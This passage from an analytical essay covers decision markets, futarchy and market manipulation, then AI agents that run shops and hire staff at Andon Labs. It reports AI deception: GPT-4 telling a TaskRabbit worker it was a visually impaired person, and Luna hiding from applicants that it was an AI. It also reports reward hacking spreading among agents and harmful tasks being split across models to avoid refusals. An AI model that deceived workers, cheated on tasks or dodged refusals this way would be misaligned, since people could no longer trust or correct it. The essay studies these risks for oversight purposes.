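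### Letting the price decide

A false price does more damage in a decision market, because the sponsor has promised to act on the price. The market takes a separate set of bets for each option, and the sponsor chooses the option with the highest price. Only the bets on that option count, and everyone who bet on the others gets that money back.

The courier company could use such a market to choose between a bonus for riding in the rain and a bonus for riding at night. Traders would bet on whether the average wait would stay below 20 minutes under each plan, and the company would promise to adopt the plan with the better odds. If the bridge closed and the other plan's odds became better, the company would choose that plan instead. With accurate prices, the market and the company's promise would together pursue short waits, even if none of the traders were customers.

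Hanson proposed governing whole countries this way, in a system he called futarchy. In his blog post *Merkle's Futarchy*, he explains that elected representatives would define the measure of national success and oversee how officials calculate it. Speculators would then bet on whether a proposed policy would raise that measure. The cryptographer Ralph Merkle suggested taking the measure directly from citizens every year instead, and Hanson objected that Merkle had dropped many of the original proposal's safeguards.

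The choice of measure matters more than who trades, because whoever picks the measure sets the goal. If the courier company replaced "average wait" with "profit per order", the same traders, still trying to get rich, could lead it to a different plan. Most experiments with futarchy take place in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose members hold tokens and make decisions through software on a blockchain. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) warns that a handful of people could build their values into such a decision, even if the members approve it in a routine vote. *Futarchy in decentralized science* (2025) examines a version for research-funding DAOs in which members choose the measures democratically.

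### Traders who gain from a bad decision

The computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 that a decision market can reward a trader for steering it to the wrong choice, even if the trader has no stake in the decision itself.

Suppose the courier company runs Hanson's market maker with *b* = 100 for each plan, and one trader knows the true chances:

| Plan | Current price | True chance of short waits |
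|---|---|---|
| Rain bonus | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Night bonus | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The night bonus is badly underpriced, so the trader wants to buy it. But if they honestly move its price to 0.60, the company still picks the rain bonus and cancels the bets on the night bonus, so the trader earns nothing. They can do better by also selling the rain bonus down to 0.55. The company then picks the night bonus, and the trader expects to gain $19.20. The trader loses nothing on the false bets against the rain bonus, because the company cancels them. The company's chance of short waits falls from 75% to 60%.

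*Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* traces the problem to these cancelled bets, because forecasters lose nothing by lying if their bets are cancelled. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) states more generally that a decision maker who always takes the option that looks best can't rely on finding the best option by paying a forecaster with a symmetric scoring rule, meaning one that treats all outcomes alike.

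Other traders can limit the damage. Anyone who knew the truth about the rain bonus could expect to earn $8.60 by pushing its price back up to 0.75, if the market was still open. The trick therefore works best just before the market closes, or where few people are well informed.

A more thorough remedy is to leave some of the decision to chance, an approach that Brown and McCormick credit to the computer scientist Yiling Chen. Suppose the company adopts the leading plan with a probability of 95% and the other with 5%, and divides all gains and losses by the probability of the plan it adopted. A bet on the trailing plan then counts only one time in 20, but its gains and losses are 20 times as large. Whichever plan is ahead, the trader can expect to gain $19.20 by correcting the night bonus and to lose $8.60 by lying about the rain bonus. Honest betting is again more profitable, but the company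 must sometimes adopt the plan it thinks is worse. It might accept that for a bonus scheme, but a city is unlikely to accept it when choosing a new bridge.

### Good news or good policy

Even honest traders may lead a decision market to a bad decision. The essay *futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that traders have to estimate how well things will go if a proposal passes, which isn't the same as estimating the proposal's effect.

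Take a company whose shares will be worth $120 if it wins a big contract and $80 if it doesn't, with equal chances. It is considering a grand new headquarters that would lower the value of each share by $5. Suppose traders expect that approval would usually coincide with winning the contract, so that the company will have won it in 80% of the cases in which the headquarters is approved and in 20% of those in which it isn't. Then the two prices are

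- 0.8 × 120 + 0.2 × 80 − 5 = $107 if the proposal passes
- 0.2 × 120 + 0.8 × 80 = $88 if it fails.

The company builds the headquarters, and every trader has priced the shares correctly. According to the essay, markets will create such correlations by themselves, because adopting a proposal that only a confident company would adopt becomes a sign of strength.

One reply is that the problem disappears if traders already know everything that approval could reveal. Once the news about the contract is public, the prices with and without the headquarters are $115 and $120 if the company won the contract, or $75 and $80 if it didn't, so the headquarters lowers the price either way. The objection is therefore strongest when some people know more than the price reflects when the decision is made. That will often be the case, since there is little reason to run a market that can't reveal anything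 new.

Randomness helps here too. If the company decides a few proposals by coin flip and counts only the bets on those proposals, traders can't infer anything about the contract from an approval, and the prices are $95 and $100. But traders then have to tie up money in many bets, almost all of which will be cancelled, so they have little reason to correct small errors.

### MetaDAO's record

The best-known attempt at futarchy is MetaDAO, an organisation on the Solana blockchain. According to CoinDesk's *Crypto VC Paradigm Invests in MetaDAO as Prediction Markets Boom* (2024), each proposal gets a "pass" market and a "fail" market in which people trade META, the organisation's own token, and the outcome depends on which market ends with the higher price. MetaDAO thus measures success by the token's value. *DAOs of Collective Intelligence* (2024) praises this design for encouraging proposals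 that maximise token value. A courier company run this way would consider restaurants in the outer district only as far as they affected its share price.

In an early test of the system, a trader named Ben Hawkins proposed to buy $50,000 worth of META at less than the market price. Solana Compass' *The Rise of MetaDAO* quotes one of MetaDAO's founders as saying that Hawkins spent $250,000 trying to push up the price in the pass market. Other traders bet against him, and the proposal failed. This is encouraging, but it is a single case told by a founder. If MetaDAO cancelled the trades in the losing market, as decision markets normally do, the attempt may also have cost Hawkins very little.

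*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* lists ways to write a proposal so that it has a higher pass price without creating matching value. The defences it describes need human reviewers, so it concludes that futarchy based on token prices can't yet be both safe and fully automatic. MetaDAO has people in this role. Blockworks reports that any three of six key holders, acting together, can remove or cancel proposals. Control is therefore split between the key holders and the price.

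The sums traded have been small. Galaxy's *The State of Onchain Futarchy* reports $2.26 million in cumulative trading volume in the platform's decision markets from May 2024 up to the time of the report. Sanctum, another project that adopted the system, drew 1,648 participants over four proposals, though some may have hoped for free tokens. According to Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report*, activity picked up in the last quarter of 2025, when six projects sold their first tokens through MetaDAO, compared with one in each earlier quarter. MetaDAO also began putting part of the projects' trading funds into their decision markets so that prices there would be harder to move.

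This shows that an organisation can run on such a rule for years. It provides little evidence about whether the rule makes good decisions, because nobody learns what would have happened if a rejected proposal had passed.

### Traders who change the outcome

A prediction market works best when traders can't influence the event. On Manifold, many people open markets about themselves, asking whether they will finish a thesis chapter or go to the gym. Chen and colleagues studied 6,150 of these markets. The hoped-for outcomes happened 4.4 percentage points less often than the final prices implied, compared with 0.9 points for markets about outside events. Much of the late correction in prices came from the person the market was about, who knew their own progress and could also decide the outcome.

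When a prediction market uses real money, traders who can control the outcome can profit from doing so. In February 2026, Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if bitcoin's price is at least as high at the end of a five-minute window as at the start. A new window opens every five minutes, day and night. If the price is just below its starting level in the last seconds of a window, a trader who holds 50,000 "up" contracts can gain $50,000 by buying enough bitcoin to raise the price slightly.

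Dai and colleagues found signs that traders did this. After the launch, net buying or selling of bitcoin on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, jumped by about 50% in the last ten seconds of each window. The jump was almost four times as large in windows where the outcome was nearly even as in other windows. Within ten seconds after those close windows ended, about a quarter of the price change had reversed, which wouldn't happen if the trades had reflected real news.

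They then looked at the tenth of all windows with the most unusual last-second trading. Normally, a side with a 90 to 100% chance of winning just before the end loses 1% of the time, but it lost 34% of the time when a late push went against it. In these windows, 821 of roughly 243,000 accounts made $8.2 million in two months, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million.

Dai and colleagues identified the 821 accounts by their profits and have no direct evidence of what the owners intended. Selecting accounts by profit would turn up some large winners even by luck. But the same accounts only broke even in the other windows, which is hard to explain by either luck or general skill. Hedging doesn't explain the pattern well either, since a trader whose contract is almost certain to pay has hardly any risk left to offset.

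The study appeared at the end of June 2026, and Bloomberg reported on it in July. On 7 August, Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price instead of the price at a single instant. From 14 August the average covered the last 60 seconds, so a push in the final ten seconds now moves the settlement price only a sixth as far. The last-second trading largely disappeared. Applied to the 79 days before the change, the same selection method picks out 921 accounts that made $7.4 million in the suspicious windows. Those accounts made $8,000 in the 79 days after it.

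The traders, their wish for profit and bitcoin itself were the same before and after the settlement rule changed. The old rule had made it profitable to push the price late, and the new rule ended the practice. Dai and colleagues also found no sign that manipulators spread their trades over the full minute instead. By the test that separates Romeo from iron filings, moving bitcoin's price was only a means to profit for these traders, because they dropped it once it no longer made them money.

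### The threats against Emanuel Fabian

Other contracts settle on what journalists report, and a trader can try to influence that too. In March 2026, Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of The Times of Israel, reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near Beit Shemesh. People had bet on Polymarket on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and the contract excluded intercepted missiles. According to Fabian, traders who stood to lose pressed him to write that the missile had been intercepted, and some threatened to kill him if he refused. He did not change the report.

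Like the bitcoin traders, the traders who threatened Fabian tried to influence the outcome, but they targeted a person instead of a price. A related danger, described in *Price as Focal Point*, is that bets on military and political events give officials a reason to leak or exploit secret information, and that this reason gets stronger as more money enters the market.

The traders as a group had no common aim of getting Fabian to change his story. Every contract has someone on each side, so any money some traders gained from a correction would have been lost by others. A trader who threatened him would have wanted the original report to stand if they had bought the other side. The bitcoin traders likewise pushed the price up or down depending on what they held. Such incentives can do great harm even without a common aim, and an investigator who wants to stop the harm should look at who holds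 large positions and what settles the contract.

A decision market can have both problems. Its measure and decision rule give it a direction that doesn't depend on who holds which contract, and each trader still has a private reason to distort the price or the result. If the courier company's traders included riders, some might bet against the rain bonus and then ride slowly when it rained. The market would correctly forecast long waits, and the company would drop the bonus, which might otherwise have worked.

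## AI systems that hire people and assign them tasks

The courier company's decision market can only choose between plans that someone has already written. A language model can also write the plan, hire people to carry it out and revise it when they report back. Andon Labs, a start-up in San Francisco, studies how well this works by letting AI agents run real businesses.

### From a goal to a list of tasks

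A business run by a language model works roughly like this:

1. The owner gives the model a goal, a budget and tools such as email, a phone line and a payment card.
2. The model splits the goal into tasks.
3. It does some tasks itself, such as ordering stock, and gives others to people through messages, shifts or job adverts.
4. People accept or refuse, do the work and report back. Sales records and cameras supply more information.
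5. The software around the model adds these reports to its next prompt, and the model keeps or changes the rest of the plan.

A language model works only from what it learned in training and the text in its prompt. A rule it wrote three weeks ago has no effect unless the model or the software around it looks the rule up.

People exercise judgement at several points in this loop. The owner chooses the goal and decides which steps need approval. Workers decide whether to take a task and how to interpret it, which matters a good deal for open-ended tasks such as making a shop window look inviting. They also decide what to report, and their reports may be the model's only information about what happened.

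The courier company's engineers had to write down that a minute of waiting costs 20 cents, but an owner who tells a language model to make a profit doesn't have to specify how patient to be with an employee who is always late. The model decides such questions case by case. The coordinator's objective depends partly on the owner's short instruction and partly on habits the model acquired in training, which the owner may not know about.

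### Andon Market

Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, the lab told Luna to open a store and make a profit. Luna, which runs on one of Anthropic's Claude models, chose the stock, prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. The shop, Andon Market, opened in April 2026 and sells books, candles, prints and games.

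In its second week, the shop Andon Market published *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name that lists decisions no human had approved in advance. They included orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, deals to sell artists' work on commission, and changes to staff schedules. Luna turned to a "Board" when a tool broke or it was unsure about strategy. An AI agent's account of its own independence is weak evidence, and The Next Web concluded four months later that every important decision had followed a human prompt.

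Luna advertised the jobs on Indeed and interviewed applicants by phone. It offered some work after a single call of five to 15 minutes. It sometimes didn't tell applicants it was an AI unless they asked, on the grounds that saying so "would confuse candidates" and put off good ones.

Andon Labs legally employs the staff and guarantees their pay. The lab promises that, for now, "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone" (Fortune, 2026).

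### A forgotten attendance policy

Before hiring anyone, Luna wrote an employee handbook. Under its rules, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. One employee was then late for 17 of 23 shifts, a rate of about three late arrivals every four shifts. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that weeks went by before Luna considered dismissal, because the handbook had "disappeared" from its memory.

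Accounts differ on how lenient Luna was in the meantime. The Next Web says Luna gave the employee increasingly serious warnings and arranged extra training. TechFeed, summarising an article in The Decoder, says Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals. On one shift, the employee opened the shop 68 minutes late while working alone. The employee had also bought food for private use on the company card and left the shop floor without permission.

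People at Andon Labs eventually stepped in, and the dismissal then took several steps:

1. They told Luna to search its memory for the handbook and to consider whether the employee was the right fit.
2. Luna found the rules and recommended only a warning.
3. A member of staff pointed out that the employee had already received warnings.
4. Luna went through the whole record and recommended dismissal, with a final warning and a two-week improvement plan as an alternative.
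5. People at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. According to Pirate Wires (2026), Luna had advised that a conversation would be the best way to do it, so a human had to hold it.

Andon Labs wrote that, to its knowledge, this was the first time an AI boss had fired a human employee, but also that Luna "needed a nudge from us". Luna had written the policy and weighed the evidence. But people raised the matter, corrected Luna's first recommendation and approved its second, which they could have rejected, so it's hard to say that the dismissal was Luna's decision.

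Andon Labs' profile on Y Combinator's website calls safety from humans in the loop "a mirage". In this case, the humans in the loop changed the outcome at every stage by pushing the agent towards a harsher decision. A reviewer who has just argued for dismissing someone is also a weak check on that decision.

### Whether the shop pursued profit

By the adaptation test, a shop that pursues profit should find ways around obstacles to making money. An employee who kept the door locked for the first hour was a clear obstacle, but Luna let this continue for weeks. The shop's balance fell from $100,000 to $61,200, according to Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers*. Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, blamed Luna's lenient management and poor business sense. In September, a reporter for the news site SFGate found no customers there, according to the headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to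 San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

The agent had the information and authority to act but did so only when reminded, which counts against the view that the shop had the goal of profit. The shop's losses alone don't show that it lacked this goal, since many people who badly want to make money fail at it, and the lab hadn't expected a profit. The evidence suggests that the agent follows direct requests well but pursues a standing goal poorly.

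An earlier series of tests suggests the same. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says that its agents regularly put pleasing customers ahead of making money. When one customer asked an agent to include "trust" and "business" scores in every message, the agent seemed to give far more weight to those scores than to profit. It even offered the customer what was effectively a loan on terrible terms. Anthropic reports that people talked a similar agent, which ran a small shop in its office, into numerous discounts, and that the agent gave away some items, including a tungsten cube. A single participant can thus change what a coordinator aims at by sending it a persuasive message, whereas the drivers at Reagan airport had to switch off their apps together to change a fare.

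### The same case with other models

Andon Labs also gave the dismissal case to seven AI models, three times each. Four recommended dismissal every time, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra never did, according to TechFeed. GPT-4o, an older model with a reputation for flattery that the lab tested later, chose dismissal in 20% of runs. The lab thinks more capable models are more likely to recommend dismissal.

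Three runs per model is a very small sample. People had also chosen the case beforehand, so the replays are probably better evidence of how models judge such a record than of whether any of them would have acted unprompted. Still, they show that an owner could make the shop stricter or more lenient by switching models, without changing the instruction to make a profit.

Hiring a replacement showed the opposite pattern. At first the choice of model made no difference, with all 21 replays recommending an applicant who had several warning signs, including many short jobs. But when a person at the lab reminded the models of the trouble with the previous employee, 18 of the 21 recommended checking references first. Luna couldn't reach any of the referees, but arranged a paid trial shift and again recommended hiring. The lab then required at least one successful reference check, and the applicant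 didn't get the job.

Petersson expects models to become less forgiving. He told reporters that companies increasingly train them "to be more ruthless and follow goals", and that letting such models fire people could lead to a future people don't want. One of Luna's staff told Pirate Wires that Luna was "a damn near non-entity" and that the job was the easiest he had ever had. Others found working under an AI manager "nauseating" and "disgusting", according to Ynet.

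### Eggs for a café without a stove

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in the spring of 2026. Euronews (2026) reports that an AI agent called Mona handles hiring and supplies, while baristas make the drinks. In the first week, Mona ordered 120 eggs, though the café has no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The baristas put its strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them.

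The baristas knew what was in the kitchen, while Mona had only what someone had written down. The café therefore relied on their objections, and would have run worse if a barista had silently obeyed every instruction. Andon Market's staff sometimes couldn't act on their own judgment. When two doctors tried to buy mugs there in June, Luna was offline and nobody had authorized the employee on duty to take their money. The purchase took about two weeks of emails, and the mugs arrived broken.

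People outside the café had no say in the experiment. Mona applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit with a sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police sent the application back. Mona also sent suppliers emails headed "EMERGENCY" to cancel its own mistaken orders. In *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) objected that such experiments waste the time of people who never agreed to take part. He wants a human to approve any outgoing action that affects others.

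RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for errands. People list their skills and hourly rates, and agents can search the listings and book someone. Reece Rogers, a reporter for Wired, signed up and found that much of the work offered was publicity for AI companies. The number of people on such a site is a poor measure of how much work agents assign. It's also hard to tell from a task posting whether an agent came up with the task or a person told it what to post.

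### Experiments with AI recruiters and supervisors

Controlled experiments, unlike a single shop, can show whether an AI manager does better or worse than a human would with the same staff. So far, they have mostly tested one part of a manager's job at a time.

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), the largest study, randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines to an interview with either a human recruiter or an AI. Human recruiters made every hiring decision. Applicants interviewed by the AI received 12% more job offers and were 17% more likely to still be in the job a month after starting. When applicants could choose their interviewer, 78% picked the AI. Luna's interviews were similar in form, but Luna also decided whom to hire, and it chose poorly.

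In *Decision-making authority, team efficiency and human worker satisfaction in mixed human–robot teams*, Gombolay and colleagues (2015) studied who should assign tasks in a small team that builds things together. The robot assigned tasks better than the human participants did, and the participants preferred to let it do so. Success was clearly measured by how quickly the team finished, so the participants gave up little by handing over the planning. Shop staff who disagree with a manager about what the shop is for would give up more by letting that manager plan their work.

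People may also obey a machine less readily than a person. In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (2013), Cormier and colleagues asked people to rename computer files by hand, a task so dull that most of them soon tried to stop. When a human experimenter urged them to go on, 86% continued to the end, compared with 46% when a small robot urged them. The study was small, and none of its participants depended on the robot for their wages.

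Hybrid groups of people and programs can also work well without a manager. Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, placed people in online networks of 20 positions. Each person could see only their neighbours and had to choose a colour different from theirs. In some groups, simple programs took three of the positions. When these programs held central positions and made 10% of their choices at random, the typical group solved the puzzle in less than half the time taken by the typical all-human group. The random moves broke up arrangements in which everybody nearby was satisfied but a conflict remained elsewhere.

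These programs made people better at solving the puzzle by being slightly unpredictable, but they didn't coordinate the group. They had no overview, gave no orders and didn't represent the group's goal. The people themselves wanted to solve the puzzle, so without the programs they would still pursue the same goal, only more slowly. Luna, by contrast, coordinates the shop's staff and supplies their goal. If Andon Labs removed Luna, the staff would have to decide for themselves what the shop should do next.

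### A planner and the people who carry out its plans

Many safety researchers worry that a group could be goal-directed even if none of its parts are. The argument resembles the case of the actor and the critic. Suppose a language model generates plans for a stall but can't carry them out, and its training doesn't reward it for what happens afterwards. The people who follow the plans only want their wages and don't care whether the stall makes money. If a street closure keeps customers away, the model's next plan will be to move the stall, and the people will move it, so together they will find another way to make a profit.

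*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, calls the general danger emergent agency and treats it as one of seven risk factors. It distinguishes capabilities that only the group has from goals that only the group has. The planner and its workers could together have both, since the planner can't do physical tasks itself and the workers don't know how the tasks fit together.

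The comparison with the actor and the critic is limited because workers can say no, ask why, do something else or tell the police. The actor always picks the action the critic scores highest, which is why Jørgensen and colleagues could prove that one agent can stand in for the pair. Whether the planner and its workers act as one agent therefore depends on what happens when a worker refuses.

Suppose a plan consists of ten tasks, each of which needs one willing person. If a share *r* of people refuse a task, independently of one another, and the planner can ask *k* people in turn, the chance that the whole plan goes ahead is

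(1 − *r*^*k*)^10.

| People the planner can ask per task | 10% refuse | 50% refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 90% | 6% |
| 5 | almost 100% | 73% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 99% |

A few people can stop a planner with a small staff by refusing tasks. But if the planner can hire from a website with thousands of people, even a refusal rate of one half hardly matters, because someone else will always accept. DoorDash drivers who declined low-paying orders faced this problem, since one driver who accepted could end a long run of refusals.

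A reviewer whose refusal is final can stop a plan however many workers are available. If the reviewer rejects half of all plans, a plan's chance of being carried out falls by half. Andon Labs had this power over the dismissal. An owner who wants human judgement to count should therefore give a few people a veto rather than rely on a large pool of workers to refuse tasks they think are wrong.

The formula also assumes that refusals are independent. If everyone who hears about a task objects to it for the same reason, asking more people doesn't help. So the effect of asking more people depends heavily on whether they can see what the task is for.

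### Tasks that hide their purpose

A planner can make refusal less likely by splitting a harmful project into harmless-looking pieces. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) demonstrated this with AI models as the workers. The difficult but harmless parts of a job went to a capable model that refuses harmful requests, and the easy but harmful parts went to a weaker model that doesn't. The combination produced results such as insecure code far more often than either model did alone. A person asked to photograph a building or collect a parcel knows no more about the whole project than the capable model did.

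A planner can also mislead the worker. OpenAI's GPT-4 system card (2023) describes a test in which the model asked a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model said it was a person with poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle. Luna's silence about being an AI was much milder, but it also kept applicants who would have objected to this from refusing on those grounds.

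Whether a planner learns to mislead people depends partly on how its makers reward it. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, points out that makers can optimise advice for how well it would work without optimising it for acceptance. Suppose plan A would earn a shop $100 if workers followed it, and they would agree to it half the time. Plan B would earn $70, and they would agree to it 90% of the time. A model rewarded for a plan's value if people follow it should recommend A. A model rewarded for what the shop actually earns should recommend B, which would earn $63 on average, compared with $50 for A. But the second model could do better still by describing A misleadingly, if that raised acceptance to 95% and A's average earnings to $95.

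The first model gains nothing from the misleading description. Rewarding a model this way would be unusual for a shop, though, because the owner wants to make money, and a good plan doesn't help if nobody follows it. An owner who keeps whichever model earned the most last month would bring back the second kind of reward, even without writing it down.

### Drexler's services

Drexler thinks people can have very capable AI without building a single agent that pursues broad goals. He describes many separate services, each doing a limited task with a limited budget and limited time. One service proposes plans, others criticise them, and people choose which to carry out. He notes that a set of rational agents needn't behave like one agent that maximises something, because there is no standard way to add up their aims and they can end up with a result that all of them dislike. The two riders who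 both wait at the station, when both would earn more at the harbour, are a small example of such a result.

On Drexler's view, a system with a planner and workers to carry out its plans becomes an agent only if people connect its services in certain ways. A shop in which one AI proposes, another checks and a manager decides has several points where somebody can change its direction. Luna performed most of these roles itself and left people with a right to be consulted when something broke.

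The essayist Gwern Branwen made the main counterargument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). An AI that can act is often more useful than one that only advises, because it doesn't have to wait for a person and can learn from the results of its own actions. Competition would then push owners to stop leaving decisions to people. In the shop, a manager's approval takes hours, while the agent can place an order in a few seconds. The argument is strongest for routine decisions, though the mistake with the café's eggs shows why it doesn't yet cover all of them. As agents make fewer mistakes of this kind, the commercial case for having people make these decisions gets weaker.

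### Many firms and no one in charge

The philosophers' question about one firm becomes harder when many firms trade with one another. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, by the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021), tells a story in which companies adopt software to help managers. The software manages staff so well that managers hand over almost their whole job to it. Companies that do this outcompete the others. They increasingly trade with one another, and they work too fast for people or governments to follow. Critch calls this network the production web. It keeps increasing its output and eventually uses up resources that people need to survive, such as clean water.

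No one in the story wants this outcome, and no single system plans it. If one company stopped, another would take over its business, and the network would keep going. Critch calls such a process robust and agent-agnostic, meaning that it leads to much the same result whoever fills each role. In the terms used for the courier platform, the production web has an emergent objective. It would pass the adaptation test, because if someone blocked one route to higher production, the network would open another.

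Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that the story seems to need AI systems that fail to do what their owners want. If each company's AI served its shareholders, it would warn them of the coming disaster and help them agree on rules to prevent it. Critch answers that helping each owner separately may not be enough if owners can't make binding agreements. The two drivers on Pigou's roads both end up on the slow road unless someone sets a toll, even though their navigation apps serve them perfectly. But tolls are a simple and old remedy, so the disagreement is largely about whether institutions could keep up.

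*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) gives a different argument for a similar worry. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so people who are treated badly can withhold something these institutions need. If AI takes over the work, institutions can gradually stop serving human interests without any attack, and people will have less power to correct them.

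On this argument, an AI that hires people is safer in one respect than an AI that needs nobody. Luna can't unlock the door or restock a shelf, and its staff could close the shop by staying at home. Ride-hailing drivers used the same power when they logged off together. Workers keep this power only while the work requires people and other workers can't easily replace them. A planner with access to thousands of applicants already depends much less on any one of them.

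Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't show that the drift has to happen. People who no longer work can still vote and own shares, and a law that requires a human veto doesn't depend on anyone's labour. Kulveit and colleagues expect these legal rights to weaken too, because those who gain from automation could use their wealth to influence the rules. How fast this might happen is a matter of judgement, and we can learn very little about it from a loss-making shop with a handful of employees.

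### When the workers are AI agents

A planner may also give its tasks to other AI agents. Human workers then have no chance to refuse them, so any refusal must come from the agents. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis et al., 2025) found that AI models carried out plainly dishonest instructions much more often than human helpers did, even though the humans gave up money by refusing.

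Reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task, could also spread among the agents. If one agent cheats and the owner accepts the result, its teammates might start to cheat too, and they might continue to do so on new tasks.

A group like this could behave as if its goal were high scores, even though its owner wants finished work and most of its members would have worked honestly on their own. If the owner tested each member separately, they would approve nearly all of them.

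Cheating may not spread through a human team the way it does among AI agents. Agents that work together are often copies of the same model, so whatever persuades one to cheat is likely to persuade the others, while a shop's employees differ in character and in what they need from the job. An agent also reads its teammate's work as part of its own prompt, and may treat it as an example of what the task requires. A person who sees a colleague steal from the till usually knows it is theft, and may lose a job or a reputation by joining in. People do copy one another's dishonesty in some settings, but only experiments with people can show how often they would do so under an AI manager.

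In mixed teams, bad habits may also spread between people and AI agents. An employee may see an AI colleague get away with a false report, or an agent may learn an employee's shortcut. Luna let 11 late arrivals go unrecorded. If its other employees had noticed, they might have started coming in late too, and someone looking at the attendance figures would have seen the shop gradually opening later, although nobody had chosen this.

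## How an emergent objective could be audited

Suppose the staff of Andon Market started coming in later, so that the shop opened a little later each month. The cause could be the lenient AI manager, a habit among the employees, or the way the manager and employees responded to each other. All three would produce the same attendance figures, so an auditor can't tell them apart by studying those figures more closely. The auditor needs a situation in which the three causes would produce different results.

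### Five steps

An audit of any coordinated group can follow the same steps:

1. List the candidate objectives. These include what the owner says it wants, what the coordinator's code or instructions maximise, what the participants want, and any as-if objective that someone suspects. Add at least one explanation that involves no goal, such as a fall in demand.
2. Find a change for which the candidates predict different results, and write the predictions down.
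3. Make the change, to an incentive or a rule, and leave it in place long enough for people to notice it and for software to retrain.
4. Compare the group's response with each prediction.
5. Repeat the test with the coordinator removed or altered.

The first four steps test what goal the group pursues, and the fifth tests which part of the group that goal depends on. Andon Labs could put a human in charge of the shop for two months. If the lateness continued, it would be a habit of the staff. If it stopped but returned when the AI managed an entirely new staff, the AI would be the likelier cause. If it returned only when the same AI and staff worked together, the cause would be how they responded to each other.

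Removing the coordinator can mislead an auditor if the coordinator's effects persist. X users who switched off the feed algorithm kept following the accounts it had led them to, so their opinions hardly changed. Auditors should therefore also introduce the coordinator to a group that has never had it.

The change should apply to a whole crowd or district. If only 20 riders out of a thousand see a new pay map, the other 980 behave as before, and so does the software that learns from them. When an auditor can't change anything, a bridge closure or a new law may provide the change instead. The conduct tests of rents similarly used existing differences, comparing places where landlords faced more or less competition.

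### Whether one objective fits the record

Past records can sometimes rule out a single objective before anyone runs an experiment. Economists developed this method to study shoppers. If a shopper buys one basket when another is cheaper, the purchase shows that they prefer the first.

Suppose two riders share €9 a week for snacks:

| | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a coffee | €2 | €1 |
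| Price of a pastry | €1 | €2 |
| What they buy | 4 coffees, 1 pastry | 1 coffee, 4 pastries |
| What it costs | €9 | €9 |
| What the other week's basket would have cost | €6 | €6 |

In week 1, they could have bought week 2's basket and had €3 left to spend, so a single shopper who made these purchases must prefer week 1's basket. In week 2, the same reasoning shows that the shopper must prefer week 2's basket, so no single objective fits both weeks.

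The riders themselves are perfectly consistent. One wants only coffee and the other only pastries. In week 1 the coffee drinker had €8 to spend and the pastry eater €1, and in week 2 it was the other way round. If the coffee drinker had €8 in both weeks, the pair would buy eight coffees and half a pastry in week 2. Both purchases would then maximise

8 ln(coffees) + ln(pastries),

and the pair would look like one shopper. Whether the group has a single objective therefore depends on how the money is split, and on a courier platform the dispatch software influences that split. It could cause the reversal by giving most of the orders to one rider in the first week and to the other in the second.

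The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a shopping record, however long, is free of contradictions of this kind if and only if a single continuous objective that rises with every good explains all of it. Hal Varian developed this condition into a standard test in 1982. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) surveys the many results that build on Afriat's theorem.

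The test is easy to compute. For each week *t*, the auditor looks for a score *uₜ* and a positive number *λₜ* such that, for every pair of weeks,

*uₛ* ≤ *uₜ* + *λₜ* × (cost of week *s*'s basket at week *t*'s prices − cost of week *t*'s basket).

For the two riders, this gives *u*₂ ≤ *u*₁ − 3*λ*₁ and *u*₁ ≤ *u*₂ − 3*λ*₂. Each score would have to be lower than the other, so no solution exists. When a solution exists, an auditor can use the scores to build an objective that fits the whole record.

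Real people make mistakes, so auditors also measure how badly a record fails. In a later paper, Afriat measured this by the share of their money a shopper would have to be wasting for the contradictions to disappear. Here that share is a third, because each rejected basket cost €6 out of a €9 budget. Carelessness may explain a 1% failure, but a 33% failure needs another explanation.

Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it. A constant objective, which ranks all purchases equally, fits any record, so Afriat's theorem requires the shopper to want more of something. Many different objectives can also fit the same purchases. Some records can't fail the test at all. If prices had stayed the same in week 2 and the two riders had spent all of a larger budget, nothing they bought could have contradicted week 1. An auditor who wants an informative record needs prices that change relative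 to one another.

### Groups with several optimisers

A group that fails Afriat's test may still be well organised. In 1988, the economist Pierre-André Chiappori proposed treating a household as several people with their own preferences, and assuming only that they reach a Pareto-efficient result, in which nobody could be better off without making someone else worse off. The riders with the coffees and pastries meet this condition in both weeks.

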